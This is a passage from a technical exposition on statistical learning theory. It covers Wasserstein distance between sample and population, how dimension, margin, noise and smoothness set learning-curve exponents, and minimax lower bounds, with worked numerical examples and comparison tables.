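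The bound from the integral is slightly too large at d = 2. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed that the largest gap for the uniform distribution on a square is of size √(log n/n), and *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) cites their result. The bound of Gottlieb and colleagues for doubling spaces, n^(-1/(d+1)) with d the doubling dimension, is looser still. They keep the factor log(8/t) because their spaces need not be connected, then replace it with the larger 8/t, which in effect raises d by one. Keeping the logarithm through the integral would give (log n/n)^(1/d) for d ≥ 3.

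### The largest gap is a transport distance

The largest gap over 1-Lipschitz functions has a second description that involves no functions at all. Picture the sample as n piles of probability, each of size 1/n, and the population as a smooth spread. The Wasserstein distance between them is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that

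largest gap over 1-Lipschitz functions = Wasserstein distance between sample and population

One direction is easy to prove. A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most |x − y| between x and y, so its averages under the two distributions differ by at most the average distance a plan moves probability to turn one distribution into the other. This holds for every plan, including the one that minimizes this distance.

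For the converse, *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) starts from a general duality. The transport cost is the largest possible sum of the average of f over one distribution and the average of g over the other, subject to f(x) + g(y) ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. Given f, the best g(y) is the smallest value of |x − y| − f(x) over all x, and this g is always 1-Lipschitz. Replacing f with the best choice for this g makes f 1-Lipschitz too. The best g is then −f, so the sum becomes the gap between the averages of f over the two distributions.

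Fournier and Guillin use a two-point example to show that the gap cannot in general shrink faster than n^(-1/2), however low the dimension. Suppose the data are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If 53% of the sample are ones, 0.03 of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is 0.03. The function f(x) = x attains this distance, since its mean is 0.53 on the sample and 0.5 under the true distribution. On average the distance is about 0.4/√n.

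The transport picture gives the rate directly. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, cut the space into nested cells and repair the mismatch between sample and population one scale at a time. With K cells, the expected total mismatch is at most √(K/n), so 100 cells and 10,000 examples leave at most 0.1 of the probability out of place. At scale ε there are about ε^(-d) cells, and the surplus travels a distance of about ε, which costs about

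ε·√(ε^(-d)/n) = ε^(1 − d/2)/√n

Each link in the chain contributes this amount, so summing over the scales gives the same three cases. The argument does not require counting functions or assuming a connected space, and it does not produce the extra factor of log(1/ε).

Von Luxburg and Bousquet compare two samples of n points instead of a sample and the population. The largest difference between the two samples' averages equals the smallest possible average distance between partners when each point in one sample is paired with its own partner in the other. This turned a question about classifiers into a matching problem that probabilists had already solved. Dobrić and Yukich had proved in 1995 that on a d-dimensional cube with d ≥ 3, this smallest average distance divided by n^(-1/d) converges to a positive constant.

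### One function that attains the rate

By 1969, as Weed and Bach report, Dudley had shown that the expected Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times n^(-1/d) for bounded data in d > 2 dimensions, and at least a constant times n^(-1/d) for any distribution with a density.

A single function is enough for the lower bound, namely f(x), the distance from x to the nearest training input. This function is 1-Lipschitz, because moving x by some amount cannot change its distance to a fixed set by more than that amount. Its average over the sample is zero, because it is zero at every training input. Its average over the population is the expected distance from a new input to the nearest training input, which is about n^(-1/d), so the gap between the two averages is also about n^(-1/d).

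With a million examples and uniform inputs in the ten-dimensional unit cube, at least 74% of new inputs lie more than 0.2 from every example, so the gap for this f is at least 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148. If the target is zero everywhere, the loss is the absolute error, and training returns this f, then the training error is zero and the test error is at least 0.148.

The function has to depend on the sample, because any function fixed in advance has a gap of about 1/√n. In one dimension it is not the worst case. The nearest example on a segment is only about 1/n away, so the function's gap is also about 1/n, while f(x) = x has a larger gap of about 1/√n.

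Weed and Bach prove the lower bound for any n points, even points chosen to minimize the distance. So for d ≥ 3, a random sample represents a well-behaved d-dimensional distribution as well as the best possible n points, up to a constant factor.

### General distributions

Few real distributions have a density on a cube, so Weed and Bach define dimensions for an arbitrary distribution on a bounded space. They count the balls of size ε needed to cover all but a fraction τ of the probability, so that a rare but complicated region doesn't determine the dimension. The lower Wasserstein dimension is the exponent at which this count grows as ε shrinks with τ held fixed, taken in the limit of small τ. The upper Wasserstein dimension lets τ shrink along with ε at a set rate, and is defined to be at least 2.

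Their theorem then has two halves:

- for any s above the upper dimension, the expected distance is at most a constant times n^(-1/s);
- for any t below the lower dimension, the distance is at least a constant times n^(-1/t).

The upper and lower dimensions both equal d when d ≥ 2 and the distribution has a density on a compact d-dimensional manifold, and they also coincide on many self-similar fractals of dimension d. The exponent is then 1/d up to an arbitrarily small error. When the Minkowski dimension is at least 2, the upper dimension is at most the Minkowski dimension and can be strictly smaller. For example, the points of a D-dimensional cube whose coordinates all have the form 1/k have Minkowski dimension D/2, because they crowd together near the origin. Any distribution on these points has lower dimension 0, because there are only countably many of them. If the probability also falls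 off fast enough towards the origin, the upper dimension is below D/2.

These rates describe large n, and data that look simpler at coarse scales can have a faster rate until n is large enough for the finer structure to matter. Fournier and Guillin prove the three rates for every n on d-dimensional Euclidean space, even for unbounded data, provided the distribution has a finite moment of some order above 2.

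### Applying the bound inside a network

The inputs to a network may have a higher intrinsic dimension than the network's internal representation of them. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, therefore apply the Wasserstein bound to embeddings, the vectors of activations that a layer produces. Fix a trained network and a layer k, and let d_k be the upper Wasserstein dimension of the embeddings at that layer. With high probability, the test error exceeds the error on n independent examples by at most the sum of three parts:

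- a sensitivity factor times a constant times n^(-1/(d_k + ε)), for any small ε > 0;
- terms that shrink as n^(-1/2);
- a label-noise term that does not shrink with n.

The sensitivity factor combines the Lipschitz constant of the layers after k with that of the best possible predictor from the embeddings, each multiplied by a bound on the slope of the loss. You can use whichever layer gives the smallest total. No layers follow the output, so the network's own Lipschitz constant there is 1, and the dimension of the outputs matters most.

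The noise term arises because labels in classification jump between classes, so the loss is not a Lipschitz function of the embedding. The proof replaces each label with the best prediction available from the embedding, and the noise term accounts for the difference, which can be large. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, the best prediction is 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the other, and its expected total difference from the actual label is 0.36. The bound counts this difference twice, so it stays above 0.72 times the slope constant even with unlimited data.

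A more basic difficulty is that the theorem concerns a fixed network and examples independent of it, which is why Yu and colleagues compute embeddings on held-out data. In that setting, if the loss is bounded, the average loss over the n examples is already within about 1/√n of the test error, whatever the dimension. The n^(-1/d) rate is needed only when training has adapted the function to the same examples. The argument would be useful for a frozen encoder trained on other data, with only the later layers trained on the n examples, because the Wasserstein bound holds for all choices of those layers at once.

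The experiments are a looser test of the role of dimension. For autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer) on the MNIST digits, the measured Wasserstein distance fell roughly as a power of n. At fixed n, it rose roughly exponentially with the estimated dimension, whereas n^(-1/d) alone levels off as d grows. With 1,000 examples, n^(-1/d) is 0.25 at d = 5, 0.50 at d = 10 and 0.71 at d = 20. Constants that grow with the dimension could account for the difference.

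Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned five ResNet image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Classes whose final-layer embeddings had a higher dimension tended to have a larger gap between training and test loss. In pretrained vision and language models, whose training losses were unavailable, lower dimension was correlated with higher test accuracy. These correlations do not test the exponent.

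One experiment comes closer to an intervention by narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. This lowered the dimension of its embeddings, but an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant rose, and the gap between training and test error did not consistently shrink. The result fits a bound in which the two quantities multiply. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's constants may be loose and that Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in deep networks.

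### One trained model

For a particular trained model, the gap is at most the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the data and not on the model, times the Lipschitz constant of that model's loss function. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out that, for networks that solve variational problems, one can measure the network's constant after training. But with a million uniform examples in the ten-dimensional cube, the distance is at least 0.148. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is then too large to be useful once the Lipschitz constant reaches 7, because it exceeds 1.

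The gap can be tiny even when the bound is vacuous, because the rate depends on the class of functions and one function belongs to many classes. Among linear functions w·x with |w| ≤ 1, the largest gap is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which averages less than 0.001 for the same million examples. These functions are all 1-Lipschitz, so the Wasserstein bound also applies to them, but it is at least 148 times larger. Von Luxburg and Bousquet find the same n^(-1/2) rate on a cube of any dimension for a more flexible class, weighted sums of distances to chosen points with a limit on the total weight. Using such a rate for a trained network would require showing that training selects from a comparably small class, and knowing the network's Lipschitz constant is not enough to show this.

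## Does dimension slow learning forever, or only delay the point where it becomes fast?

The n^(-1/d) rates above concern the size of a numerical error, or the worst gap over all Lipschitz functions, but a classifier only has to get the label right. If a margin separates the classes, meaning that inputs with different labels are always at least some fixed distance apart, the classification error is at most about K/n, where K grows exponentially with the dimension but does not depend on n. In high dimension, both n^(-1/d) and K/n stay large until n is enormous. After that, halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples under n^(-1/d) but only twice as many under K/n.

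### Learning across a margin

The cell argument for nearest neighbours shows where K comes from. Suppose the inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose also that the labels contain no noise and that inputs with different labels are always more than 0.2 apart. We can cut the cube into 5^d cells of side 0.2. If a new input lands in a cell that contains an example, its nearest example is at most 0.2 away and must have the same label. The nearest-neighbour rule can therefore fail only in an empty cell, so

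expected error ≤ 5^d/(e·n)

In three dimensions there are 125 cells, and the bound reaches 10% at 460 examples and 1% at 4,600. In ten dimensions there are 9.8 million cells, and the bound reaches the same two levels at 36 million and 360 million examples.

No method can beat this bound by much more than a factor of two on every distribution with such a margin. Suppose the inputs lie on a grid of 5^d points spaced 0.25 apart, and a coin flip decides the label of each point. Every point but one has probability 1/n, and the last point has the remaining probability. With probability about 5^d/(e·n), a new input is a point the learner has never seen. The learner can only guess the label of such a point, so its expected error is at least about half this probability. Gottlieb and Kontorovich use a distribution of this kind to prove a similar lower bound in general spaces.

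With fewer examples than grid points, learning can fail almost completely. If all 9.8 million grid points in ten dimensions are equally likely, a million examples leave 90% of them unseen, and any learner mislabels about 45% of new inputs.

### The fat-shattering bound

The calculation above covers a single rule and assumes a margin for the whole distribution. For metric data, Gottlieb and colleagues bound the error of every Lipschitz classifier that has a margin on the training examples. They measure the richness of a class of functions by its fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class γ-shatters. A class γ-shatters a set if we can choose a level for each point such that, for every way of labeling the points plus or minus, some function in the class is at least γ above the chosen level at each plus point and at least γ below it at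 each minus point.

For example, functions with slope at most 1 on a segment of length 1 can 0.1-shatter the six points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because they can take the values +0.1 and −0.1 at these points in any pattern. They cannot 0.1-shatter seven points, because two of the points would be less than 0.2 apart.

The general bound for functions with Lipschitz constant L has three steps.

- All the levels can be zero. If the class shatters some points around other levels, then functions that take only the values +γ and −γ at those points are no steeper, so they belong to the class too.
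- A function needs a distance of at least 2γ/L to get from +γ to −γ. Any two points in a shattered set are therefore at least that far apart.
- By the packing lemma, the set has at most (L·diameter/γ)^(doubling dimension) points.

To turn this into an error bound, Gottlieb and colleagues count an example as correct only if the function is at least 1 there for a positive label, or at most −1 for a negative one. Opposite labels that the function gets right are then at least 2/L apart. A standard theorem uses the fat-shattering dimension at scale 1/16, which we can call V:

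V ≤ (16·L·diameter)^(doubling dimension)

If the function gets all n examples right, then with probability at least 1 − δ its test error is at most

(2/n)·(V·log₂(34en/V)·log₂(578n) + log₂(4/δ))

If it gets all but k examples right, the bound is k/n plus a term that shrinks as √(V/n), up to logarithms.

The bound can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the classifier makes no training mistakes, because a bad classifier is unlikely to get every example right. A classifier with test error p gets n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If the class behaves like M different classifiers, the chance that any with test error above p gets every example right is at most M·e^(−pn), which is tiny once p is well above (log M)/n. The fat-shattering dimension limits log M. When a classifier makes some mistakes, its training error fluctuates around its test error by about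 1/√n, so a low training error is weaker evidence that the test error is low.

The dimension affects V but not the power of n. With L·diameter = 1, the limit on V is 16³ = 4,096 at doubling dimension 3 and 16^10, or about 10^12, at doubling dimension 10. These values only illustrate the formula, since a function that goes from 1 to −1 inside the space needs L·diameter to be at least 2, which raises the limits to 32,768 and about 10^15. The logarithms add to the delay, and even with V = 4,096, the bound for a perfect training score drops below 1 only at about 4 million examples.

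V also depends on L and the diameter, so the way we represent the data can change the delay. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (Rawal and Vishwanath, 2026) studies data arranged in a tree, such as a taxonomy. A binary tree with 40 levels of branching has over a million subtrees at half its depth. If we place its leaves in a disc of radius 1, some two leaves from different subtrees must be within 0.002 of each other, so a function that gives them values of 1 and −1 needs L of at least 1,000. The required L grows exponentially with depth. In hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, the tree fits without this crowding. Rawal and Vishwanath show that a number of examples roughly proportional to depth is then enough, but only for one finite class of targets, not for all Lipschitz functions on the tree.

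### Comparison with the Cover–Hart bound

The earlier nearest-neighbour bound for noisy labels, twice the Bayes risk plus a term of order n^(-1/(d+1)), follows a 1967 analysis by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart. Gottlieb and colleagues restate the bound for metric spaces, with the doubling dimension in place of d. As before, c is the Lipschitz constant of the probability of a positive label.

When the Bayes risk is zero, this probability is 0 or 1 at every input that can occur. It cannot change from 0 to 1 over a distance shorter than 1/c, so the classes have a margin of 1/c. The Cover–Hart analysis and the fat-shattering bound then apply to the same situation, and the slow exponent is an artefact of the Cover–Hart proof, which adds the distance from each input to its nearest example to the error bound, even when that distance is below the margin and does no harm. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude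 that the error starts to fall almost as 1/n once n passes a number of order (L·diameter)^(doubling dimension). Below that size the curse of dimensionality is real, and they note that for some distributions the nearest-neighbour error stays above a constant.

Gottlieb and Kontorovich reach the 1/n rate by compression. They keep a subset of the training examples, chosen so that the kept examples are at least the margin apart and every other example is within the margin of a kept one. The kept examples alone then classify the whole training set correctly. If there are K of them, the other n − K examples act as a test set. There are at most n^K ways to choose the subset, so allowing for the choice multiplies the error bound by only log(n^K) = K·log n, and the error is at most about K·log(n)/n.

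The table lists the number of examples at which each of these bounds reaches 10% and 1% on the cube with a margin of 0.2, where L·diameter = 10. The Cover–Hart numbers use the explicit constants in lecture notes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum. The compression and fat-shattering bounds hold with probability 95%, and the others bound the expected error.

| Bound | d = 3, 10% error | d = 3, 1% error | d = 10, 10% error | d = 10, 1% error |
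|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | 460 | 4,600 | 36 million | 360 million |
| Compression | 12,000 | 150,000 | 2 billion | 23 billion |
| Fat-shattering | 77 billion | 980 billion | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Cover–Hart | 330 million | 3 × 10^12 | 10^27 | 10^38 |

Lowering any of the first three bounds from 10% to 1% takes between 10 and 13 times as many examples, in both three and ten dimensions. For the Cover–Hart bound, it takes 10,000 times as many in three dimensions and 10^11 times as many in ten. However, a better exponent doesn't guarantee a better bound at a given sample size. In three dimensions, the Cover–Hart bound reaches 10% with far fewer examples than the fat-shattering bound, which has a factor of 16 raised to the power of the dimension.

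### When the classes touch

Many classification problems have no margin, because the classes meet along a boundary. A learner can create a margin by ignoring the examples closest to the boundary. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, finding the fewest examples to ignore for any given margin is a matching problem that a computer can solve efficiently, so the learner can search for the margin with the smallest error bound.

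Suppose the classes meet along a flat boundary through a d-dimensional cube and the inputs are uniform. To create a margin s, the learner ignores a fraction of about s of the examples, and compression keeps about s^(-d) of the rest. Gottlieb and Kontorovich prove a bound for compression with errors which, for an ignored fraction q and K kept examples, is roughly

q + K/n + √(q·K/n)

up to logarithms. With q = s and K = s^(-d), all three terms are equal when s = n^(-1/(d+1)), and that is also the size of the bound. The best margin now shrinks as n grows, so the dimension is back in the exponent.

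### Why numerical predictions need ever finer scales

In classification with a fixed margin, the learner never needs to resolve distances smaller than the margin. In regression, the learner must resolve smaller distances as the target error ε shrinks. Predicting a function with Lipschitz constant L to within ε takes about (L·diameter/ε)^d examples. This is a threshold like the one for classification, but it grows as ε shrinks, which gives the n^(-1/d) rate.

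The same difference appears in the fat-shattering dimension, which at scale γ is at most (L·diameter/γ)^(doubling dimension). The classification bound uses γ = 1/16 for every n, while a bound on numerical errors has to use a smaller γ as the errors get smaller.

### A different worst case at each n

The bound 5^d/(e·n) holds for every distribution with a margin of 0.2, but no single distribution stays close to it as n grows. The near-worst case gives each rare cell a probability of 1/n, so it changes with n. In three dimensions with n = 10,000, it gives 124 of the 125 cells a probability of 0.0001 each, and a new point has a 0.46% chance of landing in an empty cell. With 100,000 examples from the same distribution, that chance is below one in a million, while the bound is still 0.046%. For any fixed distribution with a margin, if p is the smallest positive probability of a cell, the nearest-neighbour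 error is at most (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) build a general theory on this distinction in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. A uniform rate holds for every distribution with the same constants, while a universal rate lets the constants depend on the distribution. A uniform rate describes the upper envelope of the learning curves for all distributions, which can fall only as 1/n even when each curve falls exponentially. Bousquet and colleagues argue that practitioners observe one of the individual curves, because they train on growing samples from a single source.

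Their main theorem covers classes of yes-or-no classifiers in which some member has an error of zero or arbitrarily close to it. For every such class that isn't trivial, the best universal rate is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

- Any finite class has an exponential rate. If the smallest positive error of a classifier in the class is ε, the chance that any wrong classifier fits all n examples is at most the size of the class times (1 − ε)^n.
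- Thresholds on a line, which label everything from some point onward as positive, have a rate of 1/n.
- The class of all classifiers has no guaranteed rate. Some learners' errors go to zero for every distribution, but for any learner and any slowly shrinking sequence, some distribution keeps the error above that sequence infinitely often.

The rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree is an endless series of questions about the labels of inputs. Each question depends on the previous answers, and whatever the answers so far, some classifier in the class is consistent with them. For thresholds, we can build such a tree by always asking about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be. A margin rules out infinite trees. Each time the nearest-neighbour rule makes a mistake, the new input is more than 0.2 from all earlier ones,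 so in the three-dimensional cube the rule makes at most 125 mistakes on a sequence of any length.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy labels and classes without a perfect classifier. The best universal rate for the excess error is exponential for finite classes. For infinite classes it is nearly exponential, slightly faster than n^(-1/2), or arbitrarily slow, depending on the same kinds of trees. By contrast, the best uniform rate is n^(-1/2), when one exists.

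Fixing the distribution doesn't always speed up learning, though. In *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, Antos and Lugosi study several classes with k parameters, including linear classifiers. They show that for any learner, there is a fixed distribution and target for which the expected error exceeds a constant times k/n at infinitely many n.

The usual lower bounds for regression also change the worst case with n. *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk, 2005) defines the minimax rate by taking the worst distribution separately at each n, and proves a lower bound with target functions made of bumps that get narrower as n grows. But for functions that are only Lipschitz, a single target can be almost as bad. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube and the target is a sum of layers of bumps. Layer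 j covers the cube with bumps of width w_j and slope 2^(-j), each pointing up or down at random, so the total slope is at most 1. When n is a tenth of the number of bumps in layer j, at least 90% of new inputs fall on a bump of that layer that contains no example. The learner has to guess that bump's direction, so the average error is at least a constant times 2^(-j)·n^(-1/d). If the widths shrink fast enough, the factor 2^(-j) shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. For any learner, some choice of directions therefore keeps the error close to n^(-1/d) at infinitely many sample sizes, although it may fall faster in between.

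### Learning before the exponential threshold

All these bounds guarantee a small error only when the number of examples is exponential in d. For some distributions, a learner can make progress with fewer examples. Bizeul and Klartag (2025), in *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, study functions with Lipschitz constant 1 when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, meaning one with density e^(−V) for some convex function V. Examples include Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex sets. The learner sees the function's values with Gaussian noise.

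In 1,000 dimensions, two independent standard Gaussian inputs are typically about 45 apart, so for a function with Lipschitz constant 1, the Lipschitz condition alone would allow a nearest-neighbour prediction to be off by about 45. But such a function has a variance of at most 1 under this distribution, so always predicting its mean gives a mean squared error of at most 1. Bizeul and Klartag improve on this constant prediction by fitting a polynomial of low degree m.

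- For Gaussian inputs, any such function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian distribution. The sum of each squared coefficient times its degree equals the average squared slope, which is at most 1. The terms of degree above m therefore contribute at most 1/(m + 1) to the squared error.
- A polynomial of degree m in d variables has roughly d^m coefficients, or fewer. Estimating each from n examples adds an error of order 1/n, with a factor that depends on m and the noise, so the total is about d^m/n.
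- The highest degree the learner can afford is therefore about log n/log d, which makes the squared error about log d/log n.

For Gaussian inputs and for uniform inputs on a cube, Bizeul and Klartag prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor when n is between d^5 and e^(c·√d·log d) for some constant c. (Their Corollary 1.6 inverts the ratio, but its proof and Corollary 1.7 give it correctly.) The result holds for noise variances from n^(-10) to d.

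A squared error of ε therefore takes about d^(c/ε) examples, for some constant c. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in d rather than exponential, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Halving the squared error requires squaring the number of examples, whereas under a power law it requires multiplying n by a fixed factor. Bizeul and Klartag's theorem uses a degree four below the maximum, so it guarantees a squared error of about 1/2 at n = d^5 and 1/3 at n = d^6. With d = 1,000, these are 10^15 and 10^18 examples. At 10^15 examples, n^(-2/d), the usual rate for squared error without noise, is still 0.93.

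The upper bound depends on how well polynomials approximate Lipschitz functions under the input distribution. The two-sided exponential distribution is log-concave but has heavier tails than the Gaussian. When each coordinate independently follows it, the best approximation guarantee that Bizeul and Klartag report shrinks only as 1/(log m)², so their method could need far more examples to reach the same error.

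## How do noise and smoothness change the exponent, and can any method beat it?

With noisy labels, a larger k in k-nearest-neighbour regression averages out more noise but uses examples farther away. Choosing k to best balance the two resulting errors gives a new exponent.

### Balancing noise against distance

Suppose each label equals F(x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and the target F is Lipschitz with constant L. The noise adds σ²/k to the expected squared error, which is the variance of an average of k independent noise terms. The rest of the error comes from bias, which arises because the neighbours are not at x itself and is at most L times the average distance from x to its k neighbours.

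To bound that distance, we can split the n examples at random into k groups of n/k and pick the example nearest to x in each group. The k nearest examples overall are, on average, at least as close as these k. The nearest of n/k examples is typically about (n/k)^(-1/d) away, so the squared bias is at most about L²·(k/n)^(2/d). Up to constants,

expected squared error ≤ σ²/k + L²·(k/n)^(2/d)

For fixed σ and L, the two terms balance when k is about n^(2/(d+2)), and the squared error is then about n^(-2/(d+2)).

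With d = 3, σ = L = 1 and 100,000 examples, the best k is about 100, and the noise term and squared bias are each 0.01. For k = 1, the noise term alone is 1. For k = 10,000, the noise term is 0.0001, but the squared bias is about 0.22.

We can also get the exponent by counting. To bring a typical error down to ε, a learner needs about ε^(-d) neighbourhoods of width about ε, and about 1/ε² labels in each to average the noise down to ε. That makes about ε^(-(d+2)) labels in total, so noise increases the number needed as much as two extra dimensions would. Halving the squared error takes 2^(d/2) times as many examples without noise and 2^(d/2 + 1) times as many with it.

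### When does the noise start to matter?

If we keep σ and L in the calculation, the best k is about (σ/L)^(2d/(d+2))·n^(2/(d+2)). When n is less than (L/σ)^d, this is below 1, so the learner does best with a single neighbour and the squared error follows the noiseless rate L²·n^(-2/d). That error reaches σ² at n = (L/σ)^d, so noise slows learning only once the squared error has fallen to about the noise variance. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, this happens at about a thousand examples for d = 3 and ten billion for d = 10.

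Statisticians studied noisy labels and other mathematicians studied noiseless ones, and the rates for noisy labels did not reduce to the noiseless rate as the noise level σ went to zero. *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (DeVore, 2025) closes this gap with matching upper and lower bounds whose rates change continuously with σ. The result covers Besov classes, which can measure smoothness on average over a region instead of at the worst point.

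### Smoother targets

A target that is smoother than Lipschitz is easier to predict from nearby points. For β up to 1, a function has Hölder smoothness β if |F(x) − F(x′)| is at most L·|x − x′|^β. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is not Lipschitz, but it satisfies this condition with β = 1/2. For β above 1, the function must have all derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number below β, and the derivatives of order k must satisfy the same condition with exponent β − k. With β = 2, for example, the first derivatives are Lipschitz.

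Within distance h of a point, such a function differs from some polynomial of degree below β by at most a constant times h^β. Instead of averaging labels, the learner can therefore fit a polynomial to the examples within h. There are about n·h^d of them, so the noise contributes about σ²/(n·h^d), and the squared bias is about h^(2β). The two balance at h = n^(-1/(2β+d)), which gives

squared error ≈ n^(-2β/(2β+d))

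Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that some method attains this rate over the whole class of functions with β derivatives, and that no method does better over that class. If we measure the largest error at any input instead of an average, n/log n replaces n. The theorem also covers estimates of a derivative of order q, for which the squared error falls as n^(-2(β−q)/(2β+d)). With d = 10 and β = 2, the squared error falls as n^(-0.29) for the function and n^(-0.14) for its first derivatives. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already found the same exponents and an analogous result for estimating probability densities.

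Three cases show the range:

- For d = 10 and β = 1, the exponent is 2/12, or 0.17, and halving the squared error takes 64 times as many examples.
- For d = 10 and β = 10, it is 20/30, or 0.67, and the multiplier is 2.8.
- For d = 40 and β = 1, it is 2/42, or 0.05, and the multiplier is about two million.

The exponent equals 2/(2 + d/β), so it depends only on the ratio d/β. A function with ten derivatives in ten dimensions has the same exponent as a Lipschitz function on a line. As β grows, the exponent approaches 1, the exponent for estimating a constant.

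Even so, smoothness can fail to help until the sample is very large. For d = 10 and β = 10, the local polynomial has degree 9 in ten variables and therefore 92,378 coefficients. Each neighbourhood must contain at least that many examples to determine the fit, and must also be small for the approximation to be good.

### Five exponents that are easy to confuse

The table lists the learning-curve exponent α for five quantities, with values for β = 1.

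| Quantity | α | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, noiseless labels | β/d | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, noiseless labels | 2β/d | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Typical error, noisy labels | β/(2β+d) | 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.024 |
| Squared error, noisy labels | 2β/(2β+d) | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.048 |
| Largest gap between training and test error over the class | β/d if d > 2β, 1/2 if d < 2β | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

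The largest gap and the noiseless error have the same exponent in these examples, but only the gap bound allows noisy labels. In high dimension, noise barely changes the exponent, so at d = 40 a squared error that falls as n^(-0.05) is consistent with either noisy or noiseless labels.

Bounding the excess risk by twice the largest gap also works poorly in noisy regression with squared loss. When d > 2β, this bound falls only as n^(-β/d), which is slower than n^(-2β/(2β+d)). For d = 10 and β = 1, the exponents are 0.10 and 0.17. Jiao and colleagues find a similar slowdown for neural networks. Their analysis gives an exponent of 2β/(4β+d) if it bounds the excess risk through the largest gap, and 2β/(2β+d), up to logarithmic factors, if it keeps the negative excess-risk term.

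### Why no method can do better

The single-scale Rademacher bound also had an exponent of 1/(d+2), but there it was an artefact that chaining removed. With noisy labels, the exponent of 1/(d+2) for the typical error is a real limit. The proof constructs many possible targets that n noisy labels are not enough to tell apart. Jiao and colleagues prove this for Gaussian noise and inputs whose density on a d-dimensional cube is bounded above and away from zero. They build the targets from bumps that are either present or absent, while the outline here uses bumps that point up or down.

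We cut the cube into m^d cells of side 1/m and put one bump in each cell. Squeezing a fixed bump into a cell multiplies its derivatives of order β by m^β, so the bump can be at most about m^(-β) high if it is to stay in the smoothness class. With β = 1, a bump half as wide can be only half as high.

Choosing a direction, up or down, in every cell gives one target. Two targets that differ in only a few cells are nearly the same function, so we keep a collection in which any two differ in at least an eighth of the cells. By the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, such a collection can contain at least 2^(m^d/8) targets. The squared distance between any two of them is about m^(-2β).

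Suppose we draw the true target at random from this collection. We can turn any learner's prediction into a guess at the target by choosing the closest candidate. If the guess is wrong, the distance from the prediction to the true target is at least half the distance from the guess to the true target, so the prediction's squared error is at least a constant times m^(-2β).

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often the guess can be right:

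probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log(number of candidates)

Here I is how much information the training data contain about which candidate is true. For Gaussian noise, a single label contributes at most about m^(-2β)/σ², because the label's average differs by only about m^(-β) between two candidates. So I is at most about n·m^(-2β)/σ². The logarithm of the number of candidates is about m^d. If we set m to a large enough multiple of n^(1/(2β+d)), I is only a small fraction of m^d, and any method will usually guess the wrong candidate. The squared error is then at least a constant times m^(-2β), and therefore at least a constant times n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

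In the earlier example with d = 3, β = 1, σ = 1 and 100,000 examples, m is about 10, so there are 1,000 cells with about 100 examples each. The bumps have height of order 0.1, and the noise averaged over 100 labels has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the learner often cannot tell whether a bump points up or down. Each cell contains about as many examples as the best k-nearest-neighbour average uses, which is why the upper and lower bounds match.

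Without noise, the learner has to guess only the bumps in cells that contain no example. With 2n cells, at least half are empty, so the squared error is at least a constant times n^(-2β/d).

Jiao and colleagues state the argument in a form that also covers other kinds of data. Suppose two candidates differ by about m^(-a) in the quantity we want to estimate and by about m^(-b) in the quantity we observe with noise. The squared error then falls no faster than n^(-2a/(2b+d)). When we estimate a derivative of order q from noisy function values, a = β − q and b = β, which gives Stone's exponent. In another of their examples, the noisy data are second-order derivatives of the unknown function, combined as in a differential equation, and the error includes the error in the function's slope. Then a = β − 1 and b = β − 2. For d = 10 and β = 3, the exponent is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for estimating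 the slope from noisy function values. The exponent is larger because differentiation magnifies narrow bumps, which makes them easier to detect.

These bounds concern a whole smoothness class, so a class with more structure, such as functions that depend on only a few of the variables, can allow a faster rate.

### Adapting to an unknown local dimension

The k-nearest-neighbour method does not take d as an input. The dimension enters its error only through the distances to the neighbours, and these are short if the data are low-dimensional near the query. Kpotufe turns this into a theorem for Lipschitz targets. Consider a ball of radius r around the query x with probability P, and suppose that shrinking the ball by any factor s divides its probability by at most a constant times s^d. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error at x is at most

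σ²/k + L²·r²·(k/(n·P))^(2/d)

provided P is large enough compared with k/n. With high probability, the bound holds at once for all queries, all such balls and all k above order log n. Because the ball appears only in the analysis, we can choose whichever ball gives the best bound.

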